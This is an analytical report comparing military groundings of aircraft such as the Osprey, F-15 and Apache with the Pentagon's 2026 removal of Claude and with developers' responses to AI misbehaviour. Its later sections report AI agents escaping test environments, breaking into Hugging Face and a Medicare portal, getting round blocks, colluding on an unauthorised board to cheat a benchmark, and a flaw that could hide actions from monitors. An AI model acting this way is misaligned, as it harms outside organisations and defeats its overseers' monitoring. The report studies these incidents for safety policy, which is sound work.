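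A long halt can also add to the danger it is meant to reduce, because crews lose practice. The Army was already cutting flight hours to save money in spring 2026, and *Army probes Apache transmission problem as service rushes to ditch older helicopters* (Defense One, 2026) reports one Apache pilot's opinion that accidents go up when flight hours go down. While the B-2 was grounded, its crews trained in simulators and small training jets, which cannot have replaced all of the flying they missed.

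### Triggers other than a crash

In most rows the trigger was a visible problem, such as a crash, a broken part or ill pilots. The exceptions include the B-1B bomber stand-down of March 2019, which the head of Air Force Global Strike Command ordered because a routine inspection had found badly rigged drogue chutes, the small parachutes that steady an ejection seat. The command's *AFGSC orders B-1B safety stand-down* describes the problem as potentially fleet-wide and the halt as a precaution. Each bomber returned to flying once mechanics had inspected it, according to the command's *AFGSC B-1Bs return to flight*.

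So a halt does not need an accident, though it did need a defect that someone had found on a real aircraft and could look for on the others. The second F-15 halt was similar. A laboratory result and two cracked beams set it off, though nobody would have been examining the metal so closely without the crash. The SRAM-A fits this pattern less well, because its hazard was known mostly from calculation.

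No fleet in the table was halted purely because nobody could establish that it was safe. Boscombe Down's objection to the Chinook HC2 comes closest, but its own crews kept flying the helicopter until engines began to malfunction.

### Returning before the cause is known

Commanders let the V-22, the F-22, the T-45 and the Apache fly again without knowing the cause of the problems that had grounded them, and did the same the first time the F-15 returned. Everstine points out in *V-22s Again Return To Flight After Crash With Root Cause Unknown* that the V-22's return in March 2024 was its second in under two years with "no known root cause".

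By contrast, the B-2 and second F-15 groundings ended only after investigators understood the cause. Maj. Gen. Andrew Gebara, who oversaw the bombers, said it was important to find out what had happened and deal with it before flying again, according to The War Zone's *B-2 Spirits Return To The Sky After Six Month Grounding*. Much of the difference was probably luck with the evidence. The damaged B-2 came to rest on a runway and the F-15's broken beam survived well enough for laboratory work, whereas the Osprey's gearbox had torn itself apart. The F-22 and T-45 investigators had even less evidence because they were trying to explain pilots' symptoms.

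When the cause was unknown, aircraft usually returned to service with limits on how they could fly. Osprey crews had to stay near land, and T-45 crews had to stay at low altitude. The Air Force knew what was wrong with the F-15 and B-2, so it could inspect for the fault or repair it and needed no such limits. FlightGlobal reported that F-15s that passed inspection would have no operating restrictions, and Gebara promised "full operational missions" for the B-2 from the start.

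Limits on use after a grounding can extend its effects beyond the official end date. The V-22's grounding ended after 93 days, but Marine Ospreys at first flew only non-combat missions, and the Air Force did not return its Ospreys to combat status until September 2024, according to FlightGlobal. The Air Force therefore could not use the Osprey for its main purpose for about nine months.

The Apache came back with the cause of a fatal crash unexplained and no announced limits, so it fits neither half of this pattern. On 12 August 2026 two soldiers died when their Apache crashed near Fort Hood, Texas, on a maintenance test flight. Two days later the Army stopped Apache training flights until it had "a better understanding of the root cause", according to the U.S. Army's *Army Orders Temporary Apache Stand-Down Following Fatal Fort Hood Crash* (2026). But Defense One's *Army’s Apache grounding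 prompted by deadly Texas crash will end this week* (2026) reported that an internal memo dated the same day had already set the halt to end at midnight on 18 August.

Flights resumed on the 19th while the accident was still under investigation, according to the U.S. Army's *Army resumes AH-64 Apache flight training operations* (2026). An official told Defense One that the Army had by then ruled out a transmission fault that had grounded some Apaches in the spring, but the Army had set the resumption date without waiting for that finding.

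During those five days, units held classes and reviewed accident statistics. In the hypothetical transport fleet example, a halt is rarely worthwhile if engineers learn nothing about the fault. This one might have been worthwhile if crew error caused the crash, since a week of classes could improve how people fly, and the Army may have suspected crew error. Still, the real condition for resuming flights may have been a set date, even if press statements gave a different one.

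### Emergency flights during a halt

Whiteman Air Force Base said that B-2s "can be flown if directed by the commander in chief". When the halt ended, Global Strike Command overstated the fleet's readiness by saying that the bombers could have flown throughout on the president's orders and that its ability to carry out its mission "was never at risk". Most of the fleet is based at Whiteman, where the wrecked bomber lay on the only runway, which did not reopen until 21 December. Unless crews had quickly removed the wreck, most B-2s could not have taken off for 11 days, even on the president's orders.

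Other halts had similar exemptions, decided at a lower level of command. In December 2023, Marines aboard ships in the Red Sea and the eastern Mediterranean could still fly grounded Ospreys if a three-star commander approved it as an urgent operational need (USNI News, *Marines in Med, Red Sea Can Fly MV-22s in Emergency*, 2023). The Marines were there mainly in case Americans had to leave Lebanon quickly. During the 2007 F-15 grounding, the jets guarding North America stayed on alert, and officials said they would fly required missions (Gleason, *Air Force Grounds F-15 Fleet Following Crash*, 2007).

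An exemption for emergencies makes a halt much easier to justify. In the invented example, continuing to fly cost $6 million a month in expected crashes and grounding the fleet cost $10 million. Suppose $7 million of the $10 million comes from not having the fleet in a sudden crisis. If commanders may fly it in a crisis, most of that cost disappears and grounding costs a little over $3 million. Each emergency flight is as dangerous as before, but if these flights amount to 5% of normal flying, they add only $0.3 million a month in expected crashes, so the halt is clearly cheaper.

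The Apache exemption differed in that the memo excused every unit deployed under Central Command, which was fighting the war in Iran, without requiring permission for individual flights. Apaches were regularly flying combat missions there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army resumes Apache helicopter training missions after Texas crash that killed 2* (2026). The order was in effect a pause in training, so if the fault was mechanical, crews at war remained exposed to it.

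The F-15E grounding shows that war does not always override a halt. The Air Force held the jets at Bagram, in Afghanistan, on the ground as a last resort even though they were part of a war. It sent B-1B bombers to cover the gap and moved an aircraft carrier closer, Sirak reported. The F-15E was the only aircraft cleared to drop one type of small guided bomb, but North said he did not normally need that bomb in Afghanistan. He had substitutes, and he worried that a jet might break in half, which no pilot can train for.

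Substitutes also mattered in the Osprey grounding. Deployed Marines still had KC-130J transport planes and could turn to Navy and Army helicopters, according to Marine Corps Times' *How deployed Marines are making do after grounding of Osprey aircraft* (2023).

### Suspect equipment that nobody halted

All of these patterns come from actual halts, which produce an order, a press release and usually a news story. When officials suspect a problem with a machine but leave it in service, the only record may be an entry in a risk database, which outsiders seldom see.

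Armed forces have also kept systems in service despite known faults or unresolved safety concerns. The Osprey flew for years with known faults in its clutch and gear steel. Seven of its 12 worst accidents in four years involved failed parts that the program had already listed as risks, according to Defense One's *New GAO, Navy reports warn of serious V-22 Osprey safety risks* (2025). Reviews in 2001, 2009 and 2017 had no way to check whether anyone carried out their recommendations. The RAF flew the Nimrod with its hot duct and the Chinook HC2 with its unverified software. Cheney did not withdraw the Trident II on the day the laboratory directors criticized the SRAM-A. The F-35 flies with more unresolved catastrophic risks than any other Navy aircraft.

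A second bias is that most of these cases became public because people died and an inquiry followed. In another invented example, officials doubt 100 systems and halt 10. Of the 90 left in service, six suffer a disaster that leads to an inquiry, and nothing happens to the other 84. A researcher reading the public record would find 10 halts and six disasters, and could easily conclude that ignoring doubts ends in disaster, when the true rate is six in 90, or about 7%. The Trident II and the F-35 are useful here because outsiders learned of the doubts without a disaster.

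Unnecessary halts are hard to identify, because nobody finds out whether the grounded aircraft would have crashed. Inspections give a partial answer, and the nine cracked F-15s are the best evidence in the table that a halt kept dangerous aircraft from flying. The five-day Apache halt left no comparable evidence that it was or wasn't needed.

The table can still disprove sweeping claims about what armed forces cannot do. Armed forces have grounded a front-line aircraft in the middle of a war, stopped a fleet after an accident that hurt nobody, and returned a fleet to service without knowing why it failed. The table does not show how often suspicion leads to a halt, and its rows are not independent. Two of them cover the Osprey, nearly all the machines are aircraft, and officials who had watched the F-22 return to service without an identified root cause may have found it easier to make the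 same decision later.

Most halts in the table followed a failure, but most failures may not lead to a halt. The August 2026 memo reported 19 Apache accidents of the most serious class since fiscal year 2023, with nine deaths. Press accounts of the latest halt mention only one other fleet-wide stop in that time, when the Army grounded all its aviation units in 2023 until they completed extra training.

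A fair estimate would need a list of suspected hazards, including the ones that came to nothing. The closest public equivalent is the 79 risk assessments that the Osprey's program office had made since 2010. The aircraft's four full or partial groundings between 2022 and 2024 concerned only two hazards, the clutch and the gearbox.

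## How long it took the Pentagon to remove an AI model

In 2026 the Pentagon ordered Claude, a family of frontier models made by the American company Anthropic, out of its systems. The removal took about seven months, which shows how hard it is to stop using a model once people depend on it. This is the only known case of a military giving up a frontier model that it relied on. The cause was a dispute over terms of use. Nobody at the Pentagon had found Claude unsafe, so the case cannot show what evidence would trigger a safety halt.

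The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses" and said that no supplier should be able to veto military decisions. Anthropic accepted most military uses but refused lethal autonomous warfare, which it thought Claude could not carry out reliably, and mass surveillance of Americans, which it thought AI had made possible in ways that existing law did not address. Anthropic was in effect asking for a restriction, partly on safety grounds, and the Pentagon preferred to do without the model.

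In a memo of 2 March 2026, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, warned that Claude's performance could drift and that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". But the government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, noted that the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new Claude model before approving it. In November, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was a risk because its terms ruled out "the things that we need them to do", a remark quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

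### Three deadlines

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. In March 2026 Anthropic was still the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. The Pentagon therefore had no substitute running on those systems when it ordered Claude's removal.

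On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and other heavy users six months to do so. About an hour later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label officials normally reserve for firms tied to foreign adversaries.

Sources differ on the date of the designation because it happened in steps. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. Anthropic (2026) told an appeals court that it received notice on 4 March and the determination only on 19 March. CBS News dates the designation to 5 March.

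The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, then gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems, including those for nuclear weapons and missile defence. CBS News dates her memo to 6 March and Lin's order to 5 March. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and she said she would consider them only for "mission-critical activities" that directly supported national security operations and had "no viable alternative". Any unit that applied had to submit a plan for limiting the risk.

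Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August and Davies' 180 days on 2 September. But on 2 April Davies issued a second, almost identical memo that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The new memo no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk", probably because Lin had issued a preliminary injunction against the designation a week earlier. The injunction still allowed the Pentagon to move to other suppliers, so the removal could continue without the designation.

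Orders also took time to pass down the hierarchy. The Air Force issued its own instruction, less than a page long, on 21 May, 49 days into the new 180-day period.

### Claude at war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after Hegseth's announcement. American forces kept using Claude in the war, mainly to sift intelligence reports, find patterns in them and summarise the results.

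Much of this work ran through the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, which the software company Palantir operates. Analysts use Maven to gather satellite images, drone footage and other data. They then fed the data into Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential targets, according to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline. Officials also used the technology to write one-page briefs for their superiors.

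Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day, and that AI was doing analysis that used to take days. He was describing the whole campaign, so the figure does not measure Claude's share, but it may help explain why commanders would not have wanted to lose the model that month. The burden of doing without Claude, which is C in the rule p × L > C, was probably near its peak when Hegseth ordered its removal.

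### Resistance and the cost of replacement

Some Pentagon staff were "slow-rolling" the order to remove Claude, a Pentagon technologist told Reuters for a March story carried by Military Times. One contractor said that the department's career IT staff hated the order because they had "finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". The chief information officer of another federal agency also planned to delay, betting that the two sides would settle before the deadline. Contractors had to decide whether to switch fully to another supplier or keep an easy way back to Claude.

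The reported burden of the removal was mostly extra work. Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel. Programmers lost Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software, and some stood to lose automated agents they had built to work through data. Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven because developers had used Claude Code to create many of its prompts and workflows.

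Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, said that certifying a replacement system for military use could take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon finished in about seven months, so either his estimate was too high for this case, or officials shortened the process, or both. Palantir changed the model inside Maven but kept Maven itself, which may have needed less paperwork than a whole new system. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, described the migration as "fast-tracked".

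No official has published a total cost. Anthropic told the court in California that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, but a buyer deciding whether to halt would not count a supplier's losses in C.

### Contractors and the National Security Agency

Organisations that relied less on Claude, or feared more for their contracts, stopped using it much sooner. Ten start-ups in one investor's portfolio had backed away from using Claude in defence work within days of the ban, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. Several civilian agencies blocked it on the day of Trump's order or in the following week.

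Larger contractors faced a harder job. On 9 July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and to remove them by 1 September, four weeks before the Pentagon's deadline. Breaking Defense pointed out that software companies build on each other's products, so a contractor may not know that a program it uses sends requests to Claude. Just making an accurate list of these uses could take weeks.

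The military then withdrew the September date for contractors about a month after setting it and told them to wait, according to CNews' *Ограничения коммерческого ИИ замедлили военные разработки в США*, a Russian trade report that cites the New York Times. The same report describes an exception that let the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence service, keep experimenting with Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. The agency used it to test the defences of American networks and to look for flaws in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A senior official who had recently retired said that giving up Mythos completely would be unilateral disarmament.

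Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April, a month after the designation, and the NSA began using it at about that time, according to news reports cited in Lin's order. One part of the Pentagon was therefore adopting a newer Anthropic model while another was removing the older ones. Officials thought Mythos had abilities they could not get elsewhere, which was also the test in Davies' memo. If the NSA's exception was formally granted under that test, it relied on a generous reading of the memo, which was about systems already in use.

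| Who | When they stopped |
|---|---|
| General Services Administration and the federal personnel office | 27 February, the day of Trump's order |
| Treasury | By the end of the following week |
| Some defence start-ups | Within days |
| Air Force laboratory's contractors | Due by 1 September, then reportedly told to wait |
| Maven | "Months" before 10 September, according to Michael |
| Pentagon as a whole | By 5 October, according to its spokespeople |
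| NSA | Reportedly allowed to continue with Mythos |

### The last tenth

In late August, Michael told Breitbart that staff had deleted over 90% of Anthropic's software and would delete the rest by the end of September, according to Harici's *Pentagon to fully purge Anthropic AI from systems by end of September*. On 10 September he told reporters that "about 90%" of the work had moved, including everything in Maven, and gave the same deadline. Vincent's report the next day covered the plan for the classified systems.

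These percentages are rough, and Michael did not explain what he was counting. If they are accurate, the first 90% took about 25 weeks from Davies' first memo, or just under three weeks per 10%, and the last 10% took at least five weeks. This is what one would expect if units moved the easy work first. A force that was 90% finished could therefore still have been using Claude for its most difficult tasks.

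Michael also said that, whatever the merits of the dispute with Anthropic, depending on a single model had been a mistake because that model might have fallen behind its rivals. The dependence had also made it harder to stop using the model. By September other companies' models were available on the Pentagon's own AI portal, and Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude. He was in charge of the switch, so he had an interest in saying so. In March, the staff who spoke to Reuters had called Claude superior to the alternatives. Both judgements could be right, since the rivals had six months to improve.

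On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", and a spokesperson gave MeriTalk the same statement. That was 220 days after Hegseth's announcement and six days after the last deadline. Several people familiar with the matter had told the BBC that staff were still using Claude the week before, for research, intelligence work and operations against Iran. One said that Pentagon employees had used Anthropic's tools "throughout the whole period of the controversy".

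This seems to conflict with Michael's claim that Maven had moved months earlier. The late use may have been outside Maven, or some analysts may have kept access after the main workflows changed. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, took the delay as evidence that such models are "not just plug and play".

It is unclear whether the statement covered the NSA's experiments. When CNBC asked in November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, Michael said only that it was not using it for "war activities", its supply chain or the things Anthropic refused to do. His answer did not rule out other uses.

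Unauthorised software is much harder for outsiders to spot than a parked fleet of aircraft. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* reports on an October WIRED investigation, which alleged that a contractor had connected a personal Claude agent to an unclassified Pentagon network for about two months. Accenture, the consultancy involved, says independent investigators found the allegations without merit. Even if the investigators are right, a ban on official use would not prevent this kind of connection.

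### Two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. The courts reached opposite conclusions in August and September.

On 27 August Lin ruled that the designation under the first law was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, and blocked it permanently. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reported that she also wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". The Pentagon could therefore still stop buying from Anthropic.

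The second case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which in April refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military purchases of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September a panel upheld the designation two to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

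The majority's reasoning matters for a safety halt. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the Pentagon's version of Claude after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority did not require proof of malice and thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. At the May hearing, two of the judges had suggested that the unpredictability of AI tools and the government's distrust of the supplier were sufficient grounds, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

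On that view, a defense secretary who wanted to exclude a model for lack of assurance would face little legal difficulty, at least while the ruling stands. But the law covers threats to the supply chain, so the secretary would have to present a doubt about the model's alignment as a doubt about its supplier. That argument would be awkward if the developer itself had raised the concern.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to hear it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is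 Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The court does not appear to have decided by early December.

### Why a safety halt could go faster or slower

The Pentagon spent most of the seven months replacing Claude. Switching a model off can be much quicker, as some civilian agencies showed by blocking access within days, but the Pentagon never tried to do this across all its systems. It kept using Claude until a replacement was ready, so the case resembles retiring an aircraft early more than grounding it.

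With clear evidence that a model was dangerous, commanders could presumably cut it off within days and do without it, as they did when they grounded the Osprey a week after the Yakushima crash. They would have to do it themselves because, according to Lin's order, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model that it has delivered to the Pentagon. A developer that discovered a dangerous flaw could only warn its customer.

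Staff would probably also cooperate more readily if they believed the model was falsifying intelligence. Many of those who delayed complying in 2026 thought the order was pointless or expected a settlement to reverse it. But if the problem were only that nobody could verify the model's alignment, users who had seen it work well every day might resist as they did in March.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model's work is worth $100 million a month and that replacements take it over at a steady rate during seven months. Switching the model off on the first day loses half the value of those seven months, or $350 million. Phasing it out avoids that loss but leaves the model doing the equivalent of three and a half months of full work, with all the risk that goes with it. Stopping at once is better if the expected harm from a month of full use is more than $100 million, however long the changeover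 takes. A shorter changeover reduces both the loss from stopping at once and the risk from phasing out. If replacements took over in two months, an immediate halt would lose $100 million, and a phased removal would carry one month's worth of risk.

On the first day, commanders could also stop the agents that can change other systems but let analysts keep using the model to summarise documents they can check.

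Code written by the model would also slow a safety halt. Developers had used Claude to write parts of Maven, so replacing it meant removing that code as well as the model. Such code is an inconvenience in a contract dispute, but if officials suspected that the model had planted flaws on purpose, someone would have to review everything it had written. That review could take longer than the seven months spent on removal.

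Finding replacements would be a bigger difficulty. In 2026 the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI, Google and xAI because its dispute was over one company's terms. Doubt about whether anyone can verify alignment would apply to those companies' models too. Units could then truthfully say they had no viable alternative, and much of the military's most important AI use would qualify for an exemption like the one in Davies' memo.

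## Evidence of misalignment in 2026 and how armed forces responded

The Pentagon removed Claude over a contract dispute, but in the same months evidence accumulated about how frontier models behave. AI agents, which are models that carry out computer tasks by themselves, broke into the systems of real organisations without being told to. Developers halted some of their own work in response, while the Pentagon added two models to its main AI portal. As with aircraft, the evidence consists of real-world failures, test results and written arguments.

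### Agents that broke into real organisations

The worst known case began in July 2026, when OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It meant to keep them off the internet, and it ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. According to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got out and broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and into Hugging Face, which stores models and datasets for other AI developers. They ran their own programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took credentials and a limited amount of private data. An unreleased research model did most of this, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a released OpenAI model, copied some private test data to a public page.

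About 1,200 agents that should have worked alone on a test were sharing an unauthorised message board and trying to cheat, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). The test contained 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Of the tasks the agents discussed with each other, 93% came from those 198. Within four hours they had a way to cheat that worked across the whole test, and they then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the results. This was unnecessary because OpenAI's version of the scoring system did not make the check they were trying to satisfy.

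Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the hacking was unethical and took no part. At least one wrote that it should not harm real systems, then went ahead after another agent told it to.

An OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, about six weeks before the breach. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how much this mattered, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were responsible until 20 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed. Similarly, engineers in the Osprey program had assessed the gearbox hazard but did not always tell the people who could have grounded the aircraft.

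OpenAI then reviewed its other agents' activity and found an earlier breach. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) reports that on 18 June a model researching public spending on medicines got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the site had blocked the model, which then found another way in, reached non-public information and wrote files to a government server. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records. According to Hindustan Times' *First-ever known AI hack of govt system*, the company learned of the breach in August and told Australia on 10 September, 84 days after it happened, in an email to a public mailbox.

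American agencies had milder experiences. An OpenAI agent used login details it had found online to fetch Census Bureau data, though the data was public. Other agents posted public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission on a forum. Transluce, an AI security firm, says an agent tried and failed to hack the Education Department's civil rights site, but OpenAI had not confirmed this by late September. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*, the company said none of this was a breach and the agencies reported no harm. The Irish Times' *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not know about the incidents when they happened. By late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

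Other developers had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. It disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters. The second Hindustan Times report also names Meta and Google among the companies whose agents have tried to breach companies, universities or government bodies, sometimes successfully. It does not specify which company's agents succeeded where, so it is weak evidence about Meta and Google. A risk report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

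These incidents are evidence of danger, and some did real damage, though apparently nobody was hurt. The breaches of Hugging Face and the Medicare portal both happened while OpenAI was evaluating its own models, not while a customer was using them. The closest aircraft parallel is a 1989 ground test in which a Chinook's software failed and its engine ran out of control, before any RAF squadron had flown with that software. Unlike a runaway engine, which wrecks the tester's own helicopter, OpenAI's agents damaged another company.

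### Two tests that rank the models in opposite orders

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published findings on 28 September about GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most capable released model. AISI looked for supply-chain attacks, which reach a victim through software supplied by someone else. According to The Next Web, an early version of Astra completed such an attack, unasked and on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests were simulated, and AISI had switched off OpenAI's safeguards against hacking.

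Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had published a comparison that favoured Astra. The company took the hardest tasks from the test behind the Hugging Face breach and added honeypots, tempting targets that a well-behaved model should leave alone. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went for the honeypots in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

| Test | What testers counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
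|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, honeypots | Attempts to reach a forbidden target | 56% | 0% |
| AISI, simulated network | Completed attacks that nobody had requested | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The two results can both be right, because OpenAI counted attempts and AISI counted successes. As a hypothetical example, suppose each model attempts an attack in 30% of AISI's runs, but Sol succeeds one time in five and Astra almost always succeeds. AISI would then record successful attacks in about 6% of Sol's runs and 29% of Astra's, even though the models were equally inclined to attack. That would not reassure a military user much, because the damage depends on both how often a model attempts an attack and how often it succeeds.

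OpenAI may also have trained the behaviour out of Astra in situations like the July breach without removing it elsewhere. The company says it applied what it learned from Hugging Face to Astra's safety work, and its honeypots copied that incident closely. A third possibility is that Astra recognised the honeypots as tests. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from the published figures which explanation is right.

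Neither percentage is an estimate of p, the chance of harm in ordinary use, because testers had disabled the safeguards and chosen situations likely to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with the instructions and software used in the public ChatGPT. A 100-fold reduction would lower Sol's rate from 56% to about 0.56%. Even that rate would apply only to very hard hacking tasks, which few office workers would ever set.

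By the rule used for the Chinook's software, even a model that makes no attempt in 100 tests could have a true rate of about 3%. This estimate assumes that the tests resemble real use, and AISI's findings are a reason to doubt that OpenAI's tests covered enough of it.

### The written case for releasing Astra

OpenAI published an argument for releasing Astra that has the outline of a safety case. It rated the model "Critical" for hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy that sets the safeguards a model needs based on its abilities. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI claimed that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release, and promised the details in a system card, which describes a new model's tests and known risks.

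OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out the three layers that the argument relies on. Alignment training should make the model less likely to do harm, monitoring should catch it if it tries, and security measures should limit what it can reach. If each layer missed one dangerous action in 100, and the layers failed independently, only one dangerous action in a million would get past all three. In July the layers did not fail independently. The research model was misaligned, the security controls failed, and the monitors that OpenAI used elsewhere were not running on those tests.

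OpenAI has since extended its monitoring. It calculated that its current monitors would have raised an alert more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But it made this calculation after its analysts had learned what behaviour to look for and improved their monitoring methods to match, so it is weaker evidence that the monitors would catch something new. OpenAI also expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. A monitor built much like the model it watches may share its blind spots.

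Much of the monitoring depends on reading the chain of thought, the text a model writes while it works through a task. OpenAI has said that this reasoning has become harder to monitor. If models write less of what drives their actions, the same monitors will detect less, and the evidence from July will be less informative about later models. A gearbox's chip detector would have the same problem if each new gearbox shed fewer metal flakes before it broke.

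In an outside pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and the AI safety research group Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

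After the Hugging Face breach, two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that, except where noted, the company withheld nothing important to their conclusions. This was far closer scrutiny than the Nimrod's safety case received. Still, OpenAI limited their investigation to 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That excluded the warning signs in May and the days after 13 July, when agents took control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

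METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the most serious, or at least review the company's own investigation. OpenAI has partly explained the root cause, blaming training that had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, tasks that agents could not solve and would not abandon, unauthorised communication, and agents that adopted each other's goals. CyberScoop reported that the company considered the breach as much a failure of alignment as of security.

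### Developers halted their own work

OpenAI stopped parts of its research at least four times between July and October. Most of the halts involved reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

| What OpenAI halted | Trigger | Length | Terms for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could run code or use tools that reach the internet | Hugging Face breach | Varied, with many Astra runs still paused on 18 August | Stricter isolation for each kind of work |
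| Reinforcement learning on models due for release | The breach and Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks | More secure research systems and wider monitoring |
| Its largest planned training run | The same | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
| Training and internal use of frontier models | A research model's limited access to the internet | 11 days, to 1 October | Attack tests, repairs and no internet access |

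The second and third halts rested partly on a lack of assurance. On 7 August OpenAI said that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra had not taken part in the July breach. The Preparedness Framework had already committed the company to slowing down at that level, so the doubt was enough to trigger the rule. The condition for grounding the Nimrods in 2009 had also been written before it was inconvenient to apply.

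Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as OpenAI's first in AI development over safety. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face alone. It also said that the work had caused great cost and delay, and that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. These are a developer's version of C, the cost of doing without a system, and OpenAI accepted them while rivals were still training.

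There are two accounts of why OpenAI paused training in September. Condon's Associated Press story, *OpenAI pauses training of latest AI models* (2026), says the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. OpenAI later attributed the pause to a research model that had gained limited internet access because of a configuration error. OpenAI says the pause had lasted 11 days by 1 October, so it began on about 20 September, five days before the disclosure about federal websites. The research model was therefore the likelier trigger.

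OpenAI had promised to resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It set teams of agents to break out of its research systems, and they escaped their restricted environments and reached the internet. The company fixed the weaknesses they exposed and said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This is a better release condition than the fixed date that ended the Apache halt, because the company tested its defences and fixed what failed, but OpenAI chose the test, ran it and decided that it had passed.

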